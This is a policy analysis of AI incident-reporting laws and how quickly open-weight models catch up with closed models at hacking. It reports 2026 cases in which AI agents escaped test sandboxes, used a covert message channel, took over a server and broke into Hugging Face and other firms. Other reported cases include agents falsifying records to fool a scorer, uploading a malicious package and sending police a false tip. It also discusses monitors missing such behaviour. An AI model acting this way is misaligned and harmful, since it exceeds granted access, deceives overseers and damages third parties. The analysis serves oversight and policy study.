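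There are also reasons to think it did not apply. The agents falsified records mainly to fool the test's automated scorer, which may not count as subverting OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. These findings came out 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about them.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This is generally reasonable. The theft of an employee's password is not evidence of what a company's models can do, and many reports of such incidents could distract officials from more important ones.

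However, the Hugging Face intrusion was different. Snow told the hearing that no human had directed it and that the state needed to prepare for criminals using the same capabilities deliberately. A law could exclude ordinary break-ins and still cover a model that breaks into another company without being told to.

Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in the information the state would receive about a serious cyberattack. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI has since asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

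Twenty-one days after OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion, its witness at the hearing, John Lindsay, could not yet say whether the company regarded the incident as a loss of control in the legal sense. A developer that waits for its lawyers to settle such a question could miss even a 15-day deadline.

### When a report would have been due

Assuming the events were reportable, the next table shows when reports would have been due under each deadline in the American state laws and the EU's code of practice, for each plausible discovery date.

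| Discovery | 24 hours | 2 days | 72 hours | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 27 May | 28 May | 29 May | 31 May | 5 June | 10 June |
| 27 June | 28 June | 29 June | 30 June | 2 July | 7 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | 6 July | 7 July | 8 July | 10 July | 15 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 22 July | 24 July | 29 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | 21 July | 22 July | 23 July | 25 July | 30 July | 4 August |

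Several of these deadlines are hypothetical for this case. The 24-hour rule applies only to imminent danger to life, the EU's 10-day limit to deaths, and its two-day limit to disrupted critical infrastructure. The 72-hour laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force. The most relevant deadlines are California's 15 days and the EU's five days for serious cyberattacks.

Only 19 and 20 July could count as the discovery of the Hugging Face intrusion itself, which began on 11 July. 20 July is the stronger candidate, because on the 19th OpenAI had no sign that the new alert involved Hugging Face. The EU's deadlines would also run from 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved.

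The three earlier dates matter if the agents' first escapes, or their takeover of OpenAI's server, were incidents in their own right. The evidence is strongest for 5 July, because by then responders had found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and OpenAI took it offline that day. It is weaker for 26 May, because OpenAI states only that a team observed agents using the message channel and gaining forbidden internet access.

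Responders had linked the activity to the hacking test and its message channel by 27 June. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the channel existed or understand its significance. SB 53 does not explain whose knowledge within a company counts as discovery. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

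Moving the discovery date from 26 May to 20 July postpones every deadline by 55 days, about four times the 14-day difference between a 24-hour deadline and a 15-day one.

A short deadline could still have mattered to Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 5 July, any deadline of five days or less would have required a report before the intrusion began. A 10-day report would have been due two days after the intrusion ended, and a 15-day report a week after. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 27 June, a 10-day report would have been due four days before the intrusion, but a 15-day report could have arrived while it was under way.

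Even an early report would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had recognised the company as a possible target and passed on the warning. The one clue came on 26 May, when agents used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face accounts, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion. OpenAI might have identified the risk if it had investigated the May activity thoroughly.

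### How much of the open-weight lag was left

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest starting date for the open-weight lag, because the other model in the intrusion was never meant for release. Sol was publicly available by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) named it alongside a "pre-release" model. If open-weight models trail by four months in hacking, one would match Sol around 20 November 2026, or around 19 February 2027 if the lag is seven months. Both dates should be earlier if Sol came out before 21 July.

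Witnesses at the California hearing gave similar estimates. Lindsay said models with easily removable safeguards were "a number of months behind", and Gleason, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said Chinese models were several months behind. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on hacking and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

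The table shows the preparation time that four possible reports would have left, if the recipient had warned defenders on the same day.

| Discovery and deadline | Report due | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 24 hours | 27 May | 177 days | 268 days |
| 26 May, 15 days | 10 June | 163 days | 254 days |
| 20 July, 24 hours | 21 July | 122 days | 213 days |
| 20 July, 15 days | 4 August | 108 days | 199 days |

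If the lag was four months, even the slowest of these reports would have left three and a half months. The reports in May and June could have given more time than the lag itself, because the agents were already causing problems inside OpenAI before 21 July.

By one general measure, an open-weight model has already overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka's figures imply that no public closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before about 1 September. Sol was available well before then, so it must have scored lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released on 4 November, 106 days after OpenAI's announcement and 92 days after the latest report date in the table. An earlier open-weight model may have caught up sooner. But this measure covers general ability, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might still be weaker at hacking.

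It is harder to say when open-weight models will match the unreleased model, which did most of the hacking. OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but trained to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. This suggests that an open-weight developer might be able to reproduce the behaviour by training an existing model differently, without building a larger one. None of the estimates of the open-weight lag measures how well hundreds of agents work together.

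Attackers may not need to wait for open-weight models to fully match closed ones. Gleason said at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that much less capable models can already do a great deal of damage. Kyla Guru of Anthropic described attackers who split an operation into small steps, give the simpler ones to open-weight models and return to a closed model to finish the attack. For these attackers, the lag in overall ability between open-weight and closed models overstates how long defenders have.

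### What a report would have added

OpenAI told the public about its role within a day of discovering it, fast enough to meet the strictest deadline. In its 21 July post, it named GPT-5.6 Sol, disclosed that a more capable unreleased model was involved, and warned that models could now find and exploit new weaknesses in real systems. This was more than the short statement SB 53 requires. Apart from the legal reasons for reporting, the main required item missing from the post was the date of the incident.

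On 28 July OpenAI named the software its models had exploited to reach the internet and said the models had also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had published a 23-page report by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that these voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

OpenAI also warned some of the affected companies directly. On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised server, it told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used. JFrog could repair the software, whereas a state office could only have passed the warning on. The agents then found a different flaw and used it to get out again.

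Defenders did not learn in July how early the warning signs had appeared, because OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the activity its staff had noticed in May, became public only in August. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to include these signs in a report about the July intrusion. The EU code requires the first report to describe the chain of events, so a report due on 25 July might have included some of them.

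A report in July could also have contained mistakes. In its first post, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The strongest argument for mandatory reporting is that OpenAI spoke publicly about the attack only after Hugging Face had revealed it. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would otherwise have disclosed it. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to another incident it had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. KQED raises the wider problem that outsiders cannot tell how often models escape at companies that stay silent.

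If OpenAI had reported one of the earlier events, the state would have known weeks before the public, but it is much less certain that defenders would have. More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Snow told the hearing that California's cybersecurity center was still establishing procedures for responding to reports. When asked whether the reporting portal had received any reports, Snow said the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number.

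### The open-weight model that helped Hugging Face

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack. It had first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the records it needed to analyse contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, which it estimates would normally have taken days. Because it ran the model itself, it also did not have to send stolen credentials or other sensitive data to an outside company.

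Open-weight models can therefore help defenders as well as attackers. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only the month before, was useful even though the models behind the attack were more capable. A defender analysing records after an attack may not need a model as strong as the attacker's. Access to such a model can shorten the time a defence takes to put in place, which is N in the earlier formula.

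This benefit depends on which models a defender can run. Hugging Face had the expertise and computing power to use a very large model at short notice, but a small hospital probably would not. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues in The Next Web that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is more optimistic and expects the systems that stopped this attack to stop many others.

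Willison considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. Publishing a model's weights is one way to fix that, but a closed developer can also give vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for this after the attack, though Hugging Face would have needed that access beforehand to avoid the delay. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not oppose safeguards on closed models.

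## Anthropic's incidents that were found weeks later

Anthropic discovered several of its 2026 incidents only months after they happened. In the cases with usable dates, detection took from 72 days to more than six months. Telling the affected parties then took three days in one case and nine in another. A deadline that runs from discovery, like California's 15 days, limits only the delay after discovery.

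### Four break-ins during hacking tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. It began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Three models then attacked real organisations:

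- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

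In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no further incident of similar severity.

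The July search covered 141,006 test runs and found all three cases in about a day. Anthropic had held the evidence for months, and the delay came mostly from not examining it. The company acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Unlike Hugging Face, these victims did not raise the alarm. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's automated systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic.

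Anthropic found its incidents sooner because OpenAI's announcement was public. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have had this effect, since SB 53 does not list rival developers among those the office may share reports with.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The October incidents were milder and involved ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data or web access. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

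In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide that had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms.

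The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites the local television station 6abc, Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

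The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Another model submitted one American visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form, according to a State Department official cited by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them.

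### When each incident happened and when people learned of it

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic discovered it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August at the earliest | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Three break-ins disclosed in July | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| One visa application | May | No date available | 8 October | 9 October |
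| False homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| 19 visa applications | August | No date available | 8 October | 9 October |

Anthropic gave a date for only the earliest of the July cases, which it placed in April, so the others may have had shorter delays. One of the three organisations had not responded by 30 July.

The next table separates the delay in detecting each incident from the delay in disclosing it. It compares the detection delay with an open-weight lag of four months (122 days) or seven months (213 days). Where Anthropic gave a month but no day, the figures allow for any day in that month.

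| Incident | Detection delay | Discovery to telling the affected party | Detection delay as a share of a four-month lag | As a share of a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | At least 182 days | At most 39 days | At least 149% | At least 85% |
| Earliest of the July cases | 85–114 days | 3 days | 70–93% | 40–54% |
| False homicide tip | 72 days | 9 days | 59% | 34% |

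For the visa applications, only the total delay is known. The State Department heard about the May application 130 to 160 days after the model submitted it, and about the August applications 38 to 68 days after submission.

The Philadelphia police's complaint and some press accounts combine the two delays. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police did not hear for months, which is true but could suggest that Anthropic knew all along. If Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic did not know about the incident for the first 72 of the 81 days. It could have shortened the remaining nine by calling sooner.

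A stricter deadline would have made little difference. If a law had required Anthropic to tell the police within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by 1 October, six days earlier than they did. A 15-day deadline would have allowed Anthropic to wait until 13 October. If Anthropic had found the tip within a week of its submission and then taken the same nine days to report it, the police would have heard 65 days earlier.

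The detection delay for the tip was almost five times California's 15-day deadline, and the delay for the January break-in was at least twelve times that deadline. Two of the three measured delays were longer than the 80-day delay that, in the invented example at the start, left no time to prepare even with an instant report.

### Open-weight models that caught up before the discovery

In the January case, an open-weight model seems to have caught up with Opus 4.6 before Anthropic knew about the break-in. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched it on the UK AI Security Institute's narrow hacking tasks. Anthropic discovered the break-in at least a month after that release, so even a report filed immediately on discovery would have come too late to give anyone time to prepare.

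GLM-5.2 was still weaker on long attacks, so some of the danger may not have spread by August. But the model in the January incident was an early version that may have been weaker than the Opus 4.6 the institute tested. Defenders might not have learned much about capability from a report anyway, because outsiders had been able to test Opus 4.6 since February.

For the false tip, the lag may have ended before the incident. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, in October 2025, about nine months before the tip. A lag of four to seven months would have ended between February and May 2026. Even the ten-month lag measured on some private benchmarks would have ended in August, while the tip was still unnoticed in Anthropic's logs.

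These estimates are for models in general, and nobody has measured how long open-weight models took to learn to fill in web forms. But that task is much easier than hacking, and by April 2026 DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5, a larger and newer Anthropic model, on the institute's narrow hacking tasks. Someone who wanted to flood a police website with invented tips could probably have used a downloaded model well before July.

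Reporting the incident promptly would still have helped the Philadelphia police, who could have removed the tip and checked for others. It might also have warned other police forces that an AI agent can submit false information when its instructions leave a gap, even if nobody intends it to. That warning would be useful regardless of when open-weight models catch up.

The July cases revealed little new hacking skill either. According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Their persistence stood out. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money to pay for the number, then discovered a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

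### Whether any law required a report

None of these incidents appears to have been reportable under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out every category except deception of the developer. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins. The false tip deceived the police and not Anthropic, and Haiku 4.5 may be too small to count as a frontier model. The laws in New York and Illinois were not yet in force.

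It is less clear whether the EU required a report, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. If the code of practice's five-day deadline applied and ran from 24 July, a report on the three break-ins would have been due on 29 July, a day before the public announcement. The false tip and the visa applications caused no known serious harm, so they would not need to be reported.

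The US government reacted to the October disclosures within a day. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House would require AI companies to report incidents. The administration's AI task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement did not specify penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan. The requirement could cover much milder events than SB 53 does, since the incidents that prompted it included visa applications that nobody processed.

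If SB 53 had covered the July cases, Anthropic's report would have been due on 8 August and might well have been wrong about their cause. On 30 July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and only an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package. Anthropic attributed the errors in its first account partly to its wish to disclose quickly. SB 53 would not have required the company to correct its report.

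### How far these cases support a general estimate

Anthropic's three measured delays show that a leading developer can overlook an attack by its own model for months, even with a complete record of what the model did. Three delays from one company cannot establish a typical detection delay, however. OpenAI took nine days to connect its models to the Hugging Face intrusion, so the known delays range from nine days to at least 182.

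The sample could understate or overstate how long incidents usually take to find. It leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which may have the longest delays, and incidents that companies chose not to disclose. On the other hand, Anthropic found its break-ins by going back through old records, which turns up old incidents. The sample probably also leaves out the quickest detections, because there may be no incident to disclose if a monitor stops a model within minutes.

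Future delays may be shorter. Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the break-ins and found that they reliably caught such behaviour. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Those cases show that more than two developers have had this problem, but their delays can't be measured without the dates of both the attack and its discovery.

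Outside testers can also be the first to notice an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. SB 53 does not require outside testers to report incidents.

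All of these incidents happened in tests or internal use, where the developer or its partner controls the task and keeps the logs. A criminal who misuses a closed model hides among millions of ordinary customers and may disguise the purpose of each request. The measured delays are therefore weak evidence of how long a developer would take to discover the attacks that defenders most need to hear about.

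## Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight models that followed

Defenders learned of the clearest leap in hacking ability of 2026 from its developer's announcement, without needing an incident. Anthropic announced the leap on 7 April, along with the model that made it, Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months later. GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview at building attacks on software, but independent tests have not shown that any open-weight model fully matches Mythos Preview.

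### How large the leap was

The main evidence is AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI later gave to GLM-5.2. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so AISI expects it would have gotten further with more tokens.

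These networks are easier targets than most real ones because nobody defends them, they lack common security tools, and a model is not penalized for triggering security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. It scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's results. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems, CAISI measured 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on browser flaws.

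Mythos Preview itself kept improving. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Both April models substantially exceeded the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

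Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found a major advance in building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Notes on that analysis at jc-aiwiki.pages.dev put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

If open-weight models had kept improving at the earlier rate, four to seven months behind the trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level in roughly 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 came close to that level much sooner.

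### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 70 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI, however, found it far behind. It scored 39.3% on CTF-Archive, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview, and the gap on ExploitBench was wider.

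The two findings are compatible because they cover different skills. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, and GLM-5.2 seems to have been much better at finding flaws than at building exploits.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model in between and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

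The table compares both models with Mythos Preview, whose step counts and completions come from AISI's April test. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | ExploitBench | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April (announcement) | 0 | 57% | 22 | 3 of 10 |
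| GLM-5.2 | 16 June (weights) | 70 | 21–24% | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July (weights due) | 111 | 32% | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 therefore reached one of the milestones that had defined the leap, a full run through The Last Ones, in less than four months. Whether it was as reliable as Mythos Preview is harder to judge from ten attempts each. If Kimi K3's true success rate had been 30%, the chance of seeing one success or none would have been:

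**0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 15%**

The completions alone therefore can't rule out a match, but the other results make one unlikely. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, a model from February. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target and is the most serious outcome the benchmark records. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

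By then the best closed models had also improved. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on the test where Kimi K3 scored 32.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). For a defender worried about Mythos Preview's abilities in particular, the relevant comparison for Kimi K3 is the 57%, the level the April warning concerned.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

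Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. On that schedule, the weights were due on 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after the Mythos Preview announcement.

Several outside tests show a large improvement in GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If its performance also doubled on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43%, which could still be lower than Mythos Preview's score.

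The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.

Epoch AI tried a more realistic task. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and someone who studies the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits would have required only one click from a victim.

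The most direct statement comes from Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and GLM-5.3 as having strong capabilities of the same kind. The trade publication eSecurity Planet summarised their results as showing that GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if customers and officials regard open-weight rivals as dangerous, so its comparison is weaker evidence than a test by a government institute. However, it gains little from admitting that a rival had almost caught up.

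Epoch AI's hacking index doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, because it is unclear which date its lag of six to seven months is counted from. Counting back from 16 October, when the result was published, gives mid-March to mid-April, so GLM-5.3 might have matched Mythos Preview or only the weaker models before it. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview.

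The time open-weight models took to catch up depends on the measure. One could complete the simulated corporate attack at least once after about 111 days, and one could build complete exploits after about 143. No independent result shown here establishes that an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview's performance on ExploitBench or its reliability on The Last Ones. For most defenders, the 111 and 143 days matter more than the time to full parity, because a criminal group can try many targets and does not need Mythos Preview's success rate to cause harm.

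One possible reason for the fast catch-up is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the suspicion remains unproven. If it is correct, releasing a strong closed model would help shorten the lag.

### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's removal of training data

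Z.ai said it needed the two weeks to test GLM-5.3 and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

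The two-week delay was almost exactly as long as California gives a developer to report an incident. During that time Z.ai worked with vetted security partners, so a few defenders could start early. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

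The new controls probably had less effect than the delay. Z.ai described systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, but these do not come with downloaded weights. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

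Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing hacking-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning practice environments, while keeping its general programming skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

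These are Moonshot's own figures, so they don't belong beside the independent results above. They do permit a rough estimate of how much time the removal gained. Without it, the score would have risen by 57.5 points in the 99 days between the releases of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points. At the average rate of improvement, that is worth:

**99 × 9.5 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 16 days**

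The real gain could be longer, because the last points on a test are usually the hardest to win. But it could be shorter if users can restore the missing skills with further training, which the retained programming ability might make easier.

Moonshot's aim also allows an open-weight model to match the best closed ones at hacking. The absolute frontier includes closed models, so releasing such a model would not extend that frontier, but it would end the preparation time.

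The open-weight lag for a capability ends once one open-weight developer matches it, and later restraint by others cannot restore the lag. Raschka dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November, 68 days after GLM-5.3's were due. Moonshot's removal of training data could therefore delay the spread of only those skills that GLM-5.3 lacked. Z.ai's delay mattered more because GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking.

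In October, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and limiting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If the final rules treated publishing weights as an export, they could lengthen the lag by more than either company's choice did, because they could bind every developer in the country.

### How governments and defenders learned of the leap

Most of the warnings about Mythos Preview were public. The table measures each one against 28 August, the date GLM-5.3's weights were due.

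| Date in 2026 | Source of the warning | Who received it | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's announcement | Everyone | 143 |
| From April | Restricted access through Project Glasswing | Selected defenders | Up to 143 |
| By 13 April | Early access for testing | AISI | At least 137 |
| 13 April | AISI's published results | Everyone | 137 |
| 13 May | AISI's results for the newer version | Everyone | 107 |
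| 22 June | Statement by Five Eyes leaders | Everyone | 67 |
| 14 August | Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 | Everyone | 14 |

*How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* (citizen-hacker.pages.dev) gives the date of AISI's first results. It is not clear whether Anthropic also briefed governments privately before 7 April.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders before anyone else. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

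*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes disagreement over the model and says governments thought they needed independent verification. AISI was well placed to provide it because it had run the same kinds of test since 2023. Its report was also more practical than an incident description would have been, because it advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also said that more models with these capabilities would probably follow.

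Later warnings addressed that spread more directly. AISI said open models could soon have hacking capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios, 2026, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). GLM-5.3's weights were due about two months after that warning.

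### Why a new capability is not an incident

For example, a model's ability to break into a hospital's network would be a capability, a failed attempt would be a near miss, and a successful attempt that harmed a patient would be an incident. The state laws and the EU rules generally require a report only for an incident, except under California's deception category and its copies in New York and Illinois.

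AISI's April results come nowhere near the critical safety incident that would trigger reporting under SB 53. The institute had given Mythos Preview access to a simulated network and told it to attack. Nobody stole the weights, the model did not escape anyone's control, and no one was hurt. Even a perfect score on every test would not have counted as a critical safety incident.

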